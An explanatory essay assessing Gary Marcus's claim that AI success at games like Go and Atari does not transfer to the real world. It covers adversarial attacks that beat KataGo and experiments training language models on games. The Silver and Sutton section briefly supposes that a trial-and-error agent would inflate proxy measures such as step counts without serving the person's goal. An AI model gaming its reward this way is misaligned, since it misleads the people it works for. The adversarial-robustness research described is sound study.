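# Gary Marcus's argument that success in games does not carry over to the real world

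## What Marcus claimed about games and the real world

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and was for many years a professor of psychology at New York University, known for his experiments on how infants and children learn language. Between 2016 and 2020 he argued in papers, interviews and a book that computer victories at Atari video games, chess and Go were weak evidence of progress towards general intelligence, meaning the ability to handle the range of problems that people handle. He argued that games differ from most of life because their rules don't change, programs can easily get plenty of practice, and few surprises occur.

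Chess is a closed world because its rules, possible actions and measure of success are fixed and fully specified. In an open-ended environment, new kinds of situation keep arising, rules can change, and success may be hard to define. Marcus usually called problems like chess "closed-end" or "closed-ended."

### The systems that won the games

Marcus aimed most of his argument at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google. DeepMind's game-playing systems relied on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward. In the Atari system that DeepMind described in 2015, a neural network took in the pixels on the screen and learned which joystick movements raised the score. DeepMind did not give it the rules of any game and used the same training settings for all of them. The system matched or beat human experts on a large share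 of the games.

Board games allow two further techniques. In self-play, a system trains on games against copies of itself. The opponent is always about equally strong, so any improvement shows up immediately in the results, and the supply of practice games is unlimited. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) traces the idea to a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM in the 1950s. The other technique is tree search, in which the system looks ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. DeepMind's Go programs used a statistical version, Monte Carlo tree search, that samples many continuations and tracks how well each move turned out, while a neural network estimates how good the positions reached are.

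AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, after training on millions of positions from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (October 2017), learned without human games, starting from the rules and random moves and playing against itself. It then won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero followed in December 2017. Given the rules of chess or shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, it learned to beat the best specialised programs at those games. It also outplayed AlphaGo Zero at Go.

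In their 2017 *Nature* paper on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's researchers concluded that pure reinforcement learning was fully feasible "even in the most challenging of domains", and that the system had rediscovered much human Go knowledge "starting *tabula rasa*", from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, quoted these conclusions in full and complained that they came with no statement of their limits. They do contain one qualification, that the system had no knowledge "beyond basic rules", and they don't assert that the same method would work outside games. Marcus claimed only that the wording "invited the inference" that it would. He was therefore partly attacking a view he had read into the paper, though a reader who saw Go described as the "most challenging of domains" could easily have read it the same way.

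### The case as he built it

The earliest statement of the argument is a conversation published in May 2016, *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions* (Marcus, 2016). In it, Marcus asked why nobody had simply put the Atari technique into robots that could vacuum homes and look after children. He gave three reasons. Game data is easy to generate, because a program can play any number of times. Mistakes in a game do no harm, whereas a household robot must not put the cat in the dishwasher "even once". And an Atari player has only eighteen choices at any moment, since the joystick can move in eight directions or stay still, with or without the fire button, while a robot that can go anywhere in a room and lift or press anything has a vast number. He concluded that the brute-force approach was "not extendable to the real world" for home robots and driving.

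Marcus's strongest argument is that the method needs a huge number of trials, which nobody can supply in the real world. He contrasted this with his own son, who at two and a half worked out how to climb into a booster seat from the wrong side, with perhaps one bumped head along the way. The argument about eighteen choices is weaker on its own. AlphaGo had won its match two months earlier on a board with 361 points, in a game with far more possible games than there are atoms in the universe, so large numbers of options had plainly not stopped the method. Unlike a Go player, though, a household robot has no complete list of its options drawn up in advance.

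Two papers followed in January 2018. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) set out ten limits of training neural networks with many layers, the technique behind all these systems. One was that such networks have a limited ability to transfer what they learn in one setting to another. In a widely shared video, the Atari system had been credited with realising that the best way to win Breakout, a brick-breaking game, is to dig a tunnel through the wall. Marcus replied that the system had no concept of a tunnel or a wall and had "just learned specific contingencies for particular scenarios". He cited tests in which a later system of the same type failed after small changes to the game.

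Another of the ten limits comes closest to the popular version of his argument, though he gave it only one short paragraph. Deep learning, he wrote, is best suited to "highly stable worlds" such as Go, where the rules never vary, and does less well with politics and economics, which constantly change. His only example was Google Flu Trends, a system that estimated flu levels from web searches, did well at first and then missed the peak of the 2013 season. That example concerns forecasting, and the paragraph includes no test of a game-playing system. He made the point better elsewhere in the same paper, where he observed that machine-learning contests give entrants everything they need in neat files, while everyday problems, such as a rope caught in the spokes of a bicycle, come with no training set.

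All ten complaints rested on a mechanism that Marcus had first demonstrated in 1997. He trained small neural networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks then handled even numbers they had never seen but failed on every odd one. Given 15, a network would answer 14. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the network had learned that the last digit is 0, and it turned 1111 into 1110. A person sees at once that the rule is to repeat the number. Adding more layers to the networks did not help. Marcus named the region of cases around the training examples the training space, and held that networks generalise well inside it and badly outside. He granted that these networks were simpler than those of 2018, so the experiment illustrates a possible failing in the later systems but cannot establish it. It does explain why he thought games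 so favourable. Fixed rules keep each new position similar in kind to the old ones, and self-play can fill the training space with as many examples as anyone wants.

The other paper of that month, the one on innateness, dealt with AlphaZero directly. Marcus described the cognition of any agent, biological or artificial, as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would set r and k to zero and leave a almost empty. Marcus argued that AlphaZero was not a blank slate, because its designers had built in the tree search, the structure of the board, the rules, and network layers that recognise the same pattern of stones anywhere on the board. People at DeepMind had even chosen to add a procedure for Go that exploits the board's symmetry under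 rotation and reflection, and to leave it out for chess, where it would not have applied. Marcus counted four ways in which the Atari system was closer to a blank slate, the most important being that it had no tree search. He suspected, without evidence, that DeepMind had tried that system on Go, failed and not reported it, but his argument does not depend on this.

In the same paper, Marcus gave his most exact statement of what the victories did and did not support. Players of Go, chess and shogi can see everything that is happening, whereas poker players cannot see each other's cards, and much more is hidden in business and war. Other games require different skills, such as forming coalitions and reading other players' intentions in Diplomacy, or acting in charades. Another team's strong poker program used a different though related set of built-in structures. Marcus wrote that AlphaZero's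 success therefore suggested that its mechanisms may well suffice for superhuman play at "perfect knowledge, two-player, zero-sum, deterministic, discrete games". In a zero-sum game one side's gain is the other's loss, a deterministic game has no dice or other chance events, and a discrete game proceeds by separate moves. He added that the same mechanisms might fall short on certain other games, "let alone for cognitive tasks generally", and he expected them to work less and less well the further a task was from the games they suited.

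In 2019 Marcus took the argument to a wider public with an essay and a book. In the essay, published in *WIRED* that August and prompted by DeepMind's financial losses, he argued that such systems should be trusted only where surprises are few. He wrote the book, *Rebooting AI*, with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who works on common-sense reasoning. The publisher's description contrasts AI's achievements in "closed systems with fixed sets of rules" with a real world that is "wildly complex and open-ended". Marcus and Davis used similar wording themselves in the passages quoted in Trujillo's *A Phenomenological Reply to Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's Rebooting AI* (2023). They called narrowness AI's "central problem" and wrote that flexibility "is what general intelligence, of the sort any ordinary person has, is all about". They also criticized the older tradition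 of hand-written programs, because programmers cannot foresee everything a program will encounter.

Marcus was blunter in interviews from the period. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Gary Marcus* episode of October 2019, he said that chess and Go have a limited set of moves and ancient, unchanged rules, whereas in reading "the next sentence could be anything". He said that nobody could get anywhere by applying the technology behind AlphaGo to reading, and that DeepMind had tried similar techniques on language with much less success. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 25*, he estimated that AlphaGo would need about 30 million more games to switch from the standard 19-by-19 board to an 18-by-18 one.

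Marcus (2020) summed up his argument that February in *The Next Decade in AI*, writing that narrow systems had proved powerful in games but were not yet adequate in "the dynamic, open-ended flux of the real world". He also responded to Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton had argued in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that, over seventy years of research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Marcus objected that Sutton's examples all came from closed-ended domains, namely games, object classification and speech recognition. Common sense is open-ended, he wrote, and so was the problem facing the engineers of Apollo 13, who had to improvise an air filter for a damaged spacecraft while the crew's air ran out.

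Marcus counted speech recognition as closed-ended because the system sorts sounds into a limited set of categories, but it is not closed in the way that chess is. Accents and background noise vary endlessly, and in 2016 Marcus himself had said that speech recognition broke down in noisy rooms and with non-native speakers. A critic who calls a problem closed-ended only after machines have made progress on it can never be proved wrong, so the argument is worth testing only if the boundary is drawn beforehand. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, draws a firmer boundary using the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's definition of a well-structured problem, which has a definite test for a solution, a known space of possible states and a known set of moves. Many natural problems have none of these, and Roitblat adds that when AI does succeed on one,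 people have usually first turned it into a well-structured problem.

### The remedy, and who else was worried

Marcus proposed building more structure in around the techniques that won the games, not abandoning them. In a 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, he listed ten candidates for innate structure, including representations of objects, causality, and places and paths. LeCun replied that none of the ten needed to be innate. By 2020 Marcus's proposal had become a four-part programme: hybrids that join neural networks to the explicit symbols and rules of ordinary software, large stores of abstract and causal knowledge, machinery for reasoning, and internal models of the outside world that the system keeps up to date.

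Marcus counted AlphaGo as a hybrid because it joined neural networks to tree search, a classical symbolic method, and he noted that deep learning alone played worse. On his account, its success therefore supported the kind of architecture he recommended. He thought that DeepMind's game victories showed the value of building in the right structure for the task, and that DeepMind had drawn the opposite lesson.

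Worry about games was common among researchers at the time, including some who did not share Marcus's remedy. "Games are a very, very unusual thing," the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine, doubting that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise readily. The same article describes two differences between games and the real world more clearly than Marcus had. First, a game's goal is easy to specify. AlphaZero scored a win as plus one, a draw as zero and a loss as minus one, but nobody can write down the goal of a self-driving car so briefly. Second, Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms at Berkeley, pointed out that all the successes had come in settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world", whereas simulators miss the details of touch that a robot needs to screw on a bottle cap.

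The article noted, however, that a few real problems resemble games. Chemists know the rules of protein folding roughly well enough to calculate particular cases, but there are far too many possible shapes to search them all. If that is right, the important distinction is between closed and open-ended problems rather than between games and reality, and some valuable scientific problems are closed, as chess is.

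### Three separate claims

Marcus's texts move freely between three claims, which need different evidence:

- **Claim A:** a trained game player does not cope when its game changes.
- **Claim B:** the methods that won the games will not suffice for open-ended problems.
- **Claim C:** victories in games are therefore weak evidence of general intelligence.

Claim A is about a finished player, and claim B is about the procedure that produced it. In AlphaZero's case, the player was as narrow as Marcus said, but the method was a good deal broader. A network trained on Go could not play shogi at all, yet the same procedure produced a champion when it was started afresh with the rules of shogi, which people had to supply. Conversely, even a Go player that could handle boards of any size would give no reason to expect that self-play could diagnose an illness, for which there is no perfect simulator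 and no opponent.

Inferring trouble in the real world from failure on altered games takes an extra premise, and the obvious candidate concerns the training space. If game-playing systems fail on altered games because neural networks generalise badly outside their training space, and an open-ended environment constantly produces cases outside it, then any method that yields such networks will struggle there. Much depends on whether engineers can widen the training space to include most of what matters. In 2018 Marcus considered doing this by adding altered copies of the training examples, and judged it more useful for images than for language, but he gave no general argument that it must fail. His 2016 argument, that trial and error needs easy practice and harmless mistakes, similarly depends on whether researchers can find a substitute, such as better simulators or records of what people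 do.

The wording of B also matters, because Marcus claimed in his papers that the methods were insufficient, not that they were useless. He called deep learning "one tool among many", comparing it to a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers and wrenches. A later system that used reinforcement learning as one ingredient among several, and did well in an open-ended setting, would not refute that claim. It would count against the stronger things he said aloud, such as the remark that AlphaGo's technology would get nowhere with reading. It is also somewhat unclear which methods he meant. His target in 2016 was trial and error on an enormous scale, in one of the 2018 papers it was deep learning as a whole, and in the other it was AlphaZero's particular combination of networks and search. In the paper on innateness, he admitted that nobody knew how far his own case for building in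 more innate structure would generalise, "because we haven't really tried".

Claim C has support independent of the other two claims. Some thinkers once expected that winning at chess would require general intelligence; Roitblat names Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote in 1979. But a program was able to win by searching a tree of moves. Once a narrow method is known to be enough for a task, success at the task is weak evidence that the winner has anything more. Roitblat calls it a plain logical fallacy to infer how a problem was solved from the fact that it was solved. It is harder to say how much evidence would have satisfied Marcus, because he and Davis never defined general intelligence. Trujillo objects that they instead listed its attributes, in what reads like a "wish list".

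The "therefore" in claim C is also ambiguous. AlphaZero's record might be weak evidence about AlphaZero's own abilities outside games but good evidence about where research on such methods was heading. Few people disputed the first point in 2018, and nobody thought AlphaZero could hold a conversation. The second point depends on claim B, and so on what happened when researchers applied the methods outside games.

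## Whether trained game players cope when the game changes

Marcus held that neural networks generalise badly outside their training space. He called generalising within that space interpolation and generalising beyond it extrapolation. If he was right, a trained player should handle new positions in the game it practised but go wrong when the game itself changes.

### Copying four digits

Marcus's 1997 number-copying experiment shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has four inputs and four outputs, one for each binary digit (8, 4, 2 and 1), and learns to copy 2 (0010), 4 (0100), 8 (1000) and 12 (1100). Each of the first three digits is 1 in some examples and 0 in others, so the network can learn to copy them. It then correctly copies 6 (0110) and 14 (1110), which it has never seen, because both combine digits it can already copy.

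The last digit is off in every training example. Training changes an input's connections only when that input is on, so the last input's connections never change, while every example pushes the last output towards zero. When the network is given 15 (1111), it copies the first three digits and leaves the last one off, which gives 14 (1110). Marcus found that practice with odd numbers in a different task did not help.

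The answer 14 is defensible, because the rule "copy three digits, then write 0" fits the training examples as well as "copy every digit" does. People prefer to copy every digit because they expect all the digits to work alike. Marcus wanted designers to build in expectations of this sort. He granted that one was already standard in the form of convolution, which makes a network treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image. However, convolution covers only changes of position.

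The experiment suggests that a game-playing system should cope with new combinations of things that varied during its training, but fail when something that stayed constant changes.

### Breakout with a raised paddle

In ordinary Breakout, the paddle stays at the same height. For *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues at the AI company Vicarious trained A3C, a more efficient successor to DeepMind's first Atari system, on 200,000 frames of the ordinary game. They then tested it, with no further training, on four altered versions. One raised the paddle by a few pixels, and another put a wall in the middle of the screen. In the third, the target was a group of bricks that jumped to a random place whenever the ball hit it. The fourth had no bricks, only three balls to keep in the air.

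They compared A3C with their own system, the schema network, which had trained on 100,000 frames of a miniature Breakout. These were the average scores per game:

| Version | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object labels | Schema network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.3 |
| Raised paddle | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Moving target | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
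| Three balls, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

A separate vision system gives a schema network a list of objects. The network learns small rules of cause and effect about them, such as what happens when a ball hits a brick, and chooses its moves by working backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. Its rules still applied in the altered versions because balls and bricks behaved the same way in all of them. Object labels alone don't explain the network's lead over A3C, because Kansky and colleagues gave A3C the same labels and they helped it substantially only in the versions with the raised paddle and the three balls.

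Marcus wrote in 2019 that moving the paddle could cause "dramatic drops in performance". The table confirms the poor scores but not the size of any drop, because it has no A3C score for the standard game. A3C's results were also erratic, with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 20 when the paddle was raised. The schema network did well but, as Marcus acknowledged, it apparently could not play the range of Atari games that DeepMind's system could.

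Another of the Vicarious tests gives some reason to doubt that varying the game during training, for example by changing the height of the paddle, is always enough. In this version, the colour of a brick determined whether hitting it won or lost a point. The losing bricks appeared in random positions during training, but in the test all the winning bricks were on one side. A3C showed no preference for that side, although both colour and position had varied in its training. It averaged −3.8 from the image alone and 1.6 with object labels, against 5.8 for the schema network. The scores overlapped a good deal, so this is only modest evidence that A3C had missed the connection between colour and reward.

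### StarCraft on four maps

Marcus's other video-game example went out of date within months. It concerned StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build economies and armies at the same time, on a map they can only partly see. Each player picks one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and call for different strategies. Marcus (2019), in *DeepMind's Losses and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that DeepMind's system beat humans on one map with one race, did worse on other maps and with other races, and needed retraining from scratch to switch races.

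DeepMind called this system AlphaStar. In his 2018 paper on innateness, written a year before DeepMind announced the StarCraft system, Marcus had used "AlphaStar" as his own collective name for AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. His comments about AlphaStar in that paper are therefore about the board-game programs.

Marcus's 2019 description fits the version that DeepMind announced in *AlphaStar* (January 2019). DeepMind had trained it only to play Protoss against Protoss on one map, where it beat each of two professionals five games to none. The announcement contains no results for other maps or races, so it doesn't support his remark about poorer results. DeepMind said it had chosen one race to save training time and that the same procedure would work for any race.

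*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reported in *Nature* in October 2019 that AlphaStar had reached the game's top league with all three races, on four maps, with ratings above 99.8% of ranked human players. The same training method worked for every race, but each race needed its own neural network, which trained for 44 days. Marcus was therefore right that switching races meant retraining.

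A few weeks before the evaluation, the game's publisher changed the set of maps in official play, which would have been a natural test of claim A. Vinyals and colleagues explain in a footnote that they used only the four old maps that remained among the new seven, instead of retraining AlphaStar. Human players could also choose as few as four maps, so the rating was fair, but the evaluation did not show how AlphaStar would have played on a map it had never seen.

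DeepMind tried to prepare AlphaStar for unfamiliar opponents. *AlphaStar*, DeepMind's October 2019 announcement, explains that a system in ordinary self-play can forget how to beat its earlier versions and keep cycling through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind therefore trained a league of players, some of which existed only to expose the flaws of the main ones. The main players steadily improved against test opponents that the league had never met, which is evidence that more varied practice helps. Vinyals and colleagues did not measure whether a person could learn to exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

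### A ring of stones in Go

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) ran that kind of test on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo learns by self-play and uses tree search, much as AlphaZero does. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play KataGo repeatedly. KataGo did not learn during these games. The adversary played only legal moves. It could find out which moves KataGo was likely to make in any position, but it had no access to KataGo's internal connections.

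The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked this trick with a simple patch and trained a new adversary. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

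This adversary played Go so badly that amateurs beat it, but it won all 1,048 of its test games against a version of KataGo that played without search. It won 97% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move and 72% when KataGo examined ten million. Even at 4,000 positions, KataGo is far stronger than any human in ordinary play.

KataGo lost even though the rules, the board and the goal were the same as in training, and only the opponent's style was new. The result therefore goes beyond claim A and beyond what Marcus expected, since his 2019 essay gave Go as an example of a setting with few enough surprises to trust such systems. KataGo's defeats show that even a closed world can contain large sets of positions that rarely come up in self-play.

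Gleave, McLean and colleagues note in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) that such rings seldom occur in human games. Gleave told the *Financial Times* that the programs probably failed because the tactic is so rare that they had not trained on enough similar games (the report appears in The Lowdown Blog's *Rumors of humanity's irrelevance may be premature*, 2023). This explanation is close to Marcus's account of the training space, though the researchers called the exact cause a matter of conjecture.

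Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player and one of the researchers, learned the tactic by studying the adversary's games. In February 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that he had beaten a top program in 14 of 15 games. In *David beats Go-liath*, Marcus called the victory a reminder that we can never be sure such systems "really can extend what they know to novel circumstances", and compared the program's loss to the problems of driverless cars and chatbots.

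The comparison is looser than Marcus made it sound. People had used KataGo since 2019 without finding the weakness. The adversary found it only after training against a version of KataGo that could not adapt, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. A weakness this well hidden matters a great deal where somebody has a motive to look for it, but it is little evidence of how often a system will fail when nobody is trying to make it fail.

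Marcus also blamed deep learning, but KataGo combines deep learning with search, the kind of hybrid he had praised in AlphaGo. Search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. Marcus could reply that KataGo has the wrong built-in structure, since nothing in it represents a ring of stones as a single thing that an opponent can surround. That is plausible, but it means that being a hybrid is not enough to prevent the weakness.

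KataGo still beats the best humans in ordinary play. This is consistent with Marcus's argument, because he never denied that such systems excel inside their training space. Gleave and colleagues describe the gap between performance inside and outside that space as one between average-case and worst-case performance.

The weakness seems to come from AlphaZero-style training generally, rather than from KataGo alone. The adversary, which loses to amateurs, trained only against KataGo but also won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People have since used its tactic to beat several more. A DeepMind team separately trained an opponent that won 65% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero using a moderate amount of search. These results don't show that every kind of reinforcement learning has the same weakness, and researchers have yet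 to show whether a league like AlphaStar's would have prevented it.

### Attempts to train the weakness away

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started a small fraction of its self-play games from positions containing rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won fewer than one game in 50 against the retrained KataGo, even when KataGo searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games using a slightly different ring.

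Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

- **More practice positions.** Wu went on adding ring positions. A new adversary still won 56% of its games against the KataGo of May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.
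- **Repeated attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat nearly all the attacks it had practised against. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation, won 81% of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096.
- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's convolutional network might have been judging groups of stones too locally. The researchers therefore trained a Go program on a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached professional strength and lost 78% of its games to a ring attack.

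Most of the new attacks were still rings, differing from the old ones in size, position or the stones inside. People can defend against all these variations equally easily, and a novice can learn how from a short explanation. KataGo trained on many rings and still did not learn a general concept of one. This is better evidence than the Breakout scores for Marcus's view that such systems learn "specific contingencies", because the researchers had added the missing cases to KataGo's training.

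Training on a wider range of conditions does help game players cope with some changes. Marcus had expected a new board size to require millions more games, but Wu trained a single KataGo network on boards of many sizes, and it switches between them without retraining. This result is also compatible with Marcus's argument, since he accepted that extra examples can enlarge the training space, but it shows that the limit he pointed to came from how DeepMind had trained its player.

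Go programs' weakness against rings of stones may also depend on how many attacks they train against. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, and think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. Finding the attacks was harder, and took 18 times as much computation as training the defence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the KataGo attack and describes quicker ways to search for weaknesses, along with a training method, MAESTRO, that selects environments and opponents together.

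Marcus's argument could still hold even if no ring of stones could beat KataGo, provided that its designers had to include every important type of ring in its training. Varied practice would weaken the argument if it prepared a player for kinds of change that its designers had left out, as researchers hoped it would when they began training agents on many different tasks.

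## Whether the methods that won games worked elsewhere

Claim B is about methods, not the trained systems they produce. In 2018 Marcus made a testable guess about it. He thought that handling both Atari and board games would likely require "a broader set of innate machinery" than either DeepMind's Atari system or AlphaZero had.

### One method for Atari and Go

The test came the next year. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, described MuZero, a DeepMind system that handles both kinds of game. When AlphaZero looks ahead, a simulator programmed with the rules works out the position after each imagined move. MuZero has to learn a substitute for that simulator, using three connected networks:

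1. The first turns recent screens or board positions into a set of numbers, the hidden state: s₀ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
2. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state: rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ).
3. The third estimates from a hidden state which actions are promising and how well the game will go from there: pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ).

MuZero applies the second network repeatedly to search through imagined lines of play, 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari. It then makes a move and records what happens. Training adjusts all three networks together so that their predictions, up to five moves ahead, match the rewards that followed, the eventual results and the moves that came out best in the search. The hidden state only has to support those predictions, so it doesn't have to resemble a board.

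MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record for average score across 57 Atari games. It did this with less knowledge of the games than AlphaZero, which counts against Marcus's guess, but it still had more built in than the Atari system. DeepMind's programmers supplied the tree search, the convolutional layers, the list of possible actions and the legal moves in each real position. They used the same method for every game but trained a separate copy of MuZero for each one.

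Marcus had also written that tree search was "of little value" in Atari. That was roughly true once a system had been trained, since MuZero played Atari well even when it skipped the search and made the move its network rated highest. But it was wrong about training, because in *Ms. Pac-Man* a version of MuZero that learned without search improved more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

MuZero did less to answer Marcus's older objection, that trial and error needs more practice than the real world allows. A version designed to learn from less data still used 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of non-stop play. MuZero planned with a learned model instead of a simulator, but it still practiced in a perfect simulator, the Atari emulator. It also scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must complete a long series of steps before earning any points, while a human tester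 scored 4,753.

### Silver and Sutton's case

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project and worked on MuZero, thinks the methods already work outside games. "We've moved from a simple game with simple rules to the real world," he told Hurley in *Where does AlphaGo go now?* (2025), giving nuclear fusion and the search for cures as examples. The fusion work is a real case of transfer from games. In 2022 DeepMind and Swiss physicists used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a controller for the magnets that hold the plasma in an experimental reactor. The controller then worked on the actual reactor, which shows that an imperfect simulator can be good enough, though the method still depended on having one.

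Silver and Richard Sutton set out the general argument in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They argue that language models learn mostly from what people have written, which cannot take them far beyond what people already know. AlphaZero found its own strategies because it learned from the consequences of its moves. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn the same way over months or years of acting in the world, with rewards based on measurable results. For example, an agent that helps someone get fit could learn from the person's heart rate, sleep and step count.

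In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton concede that the game-playing agents of the 2010s did not get from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. They and Marcus therefore largely agree about the record up to about 2020. Silver and Sutton think language models now make that step possible, because an agent that starts with broad knowledge can act through computers and turn a person's loosely stated goal into something measurable. If the goal is to get fitter, for example, the agent could use step counts as one measure. It is still unproven that pursuing such measures would achieve the person's goal, because step counts are easy to raise without getting fitter, and a system that learns by trial and error will tend to find such shortcuts.

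### Reinforcement learning on language models

Reinforcement learning became prominent again with language models that reason in writing before they answer. In the usual procedure, the model writes several answers to the same problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that passed.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, give the formula for the scoring step in a widely used version called GRPO. Each answer i gets a reward rᵢ, and its "advantage" is how far it beat the average for its group, divided by the spread:

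Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose a model writes eight answers, and the two correct ones get a reward of 1 while the other six get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of every word in the correct answers and lowers the probability of every word in the wrong ones. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

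The Chinese company DeepSeek made this approach famous with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. It first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. A program checked final answers against known solutions or ran the code against tests, and the model received a small extra reward for using the right format. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

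Unlike AlphaZero, which its name recalls, R1-Zero started from a model that had already been trained. DeepSeek had trained that model on nearly 15 trillion words and fragments of words, which is how it scored 15.6% before reinforcement learning. Without that training, all the answers in nearly every group would have been wrong, leaving little to reinforce. AlphaZero could start untrained because even two players moving at random eventually produce a winner.

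The method that worked on language models used trial and error with an automatic score, as the winning Go systems had, but dropped the opponent, the tree search and learning from scratch. This fits claim B as Marcus put it in his papers, but not his blunter remark about AlphaGo's technology and reading. Although reinforcement learning did not teach these models to read, it greatly improved what they could do with what they had read.

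### Teaching language models with games

Since 2025, several teams have tested transfer from games directly, by training language models on games and then giving them mathematics problems.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, used self-play on noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides, and the only reward was the result of the game. Because the first player at noughts and crosses has an advantage, the researchers compared each result with the average for that game and that side. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table gives average scores on eight tests, mostly of mathematics and science:

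| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have had little or no training in how to answer questions, and they gained 8 to 10.5 points. The last two already had such training and gained 2.0 and 1.4. Much of what the base models learned from games may therefore have been how to work through a problem and finish it, which other training also teaches. Liu and colleagues found some habits that appeared in both settings, such as considering a problem case by case. But playing games was not enough in itself, since practice against an opponent that moved at random did not help.

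Yuan and colleagues tested SPIRAL's method on a model already trained to reason, and the model's average score on seven tests rose from 60.7 to 63.8. The whole net gain came from a set of algebra word problems and a competition paper of only 40 questions, on which the model got four more right. Its score on graduate-level science fell by two points.

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, trained a model that can read images on positions from the game *Snake* and on a puzzle about rotated objects. Its average score on three sets of visual mathematics problems rose from 47.7 to 50.6, slightly above the 50.1 of a similar model trained on mathematics. But the *Snake* prompts included hints on how to reason, such as calculating distances to the nearest apple. With *Snake* alone and no hints, the score rose only to 48.0. Gains were much larger on questions about counting and arithmetic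 in simple three-dimensional scenes, where the score rose from 54.9 to 80.4 even without hints. Training with random labels gave almost no improvement on these questions, which suggests that the content of the game mattered.

The experiment closest to AlphaZero's method is *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), in which a model learns from a search that ranks the possible moves in a game. The model's win rate in unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45%, and its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6. It was again a base model, and the benefit varied between models.

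The clearest negative result comes from Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*. They trained a small model on 100 games. Its accuracy on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and problems, rose from 56.0% to 63.5%, compared with 62.3% for a copy trained on mathematics and 59.0% for one trained on programming. But its accuracy on problems from mathematics competitions went from 78.6% to 78.4%, and its results on real programming tasks showed no clear change. Some of the Reasoning Gym gain probably came from shorter answers, since the share cut off at the length limit fell from 23% to 7%. When the limit was tighter, the copy trained on mathematics did better than the one trained on games.

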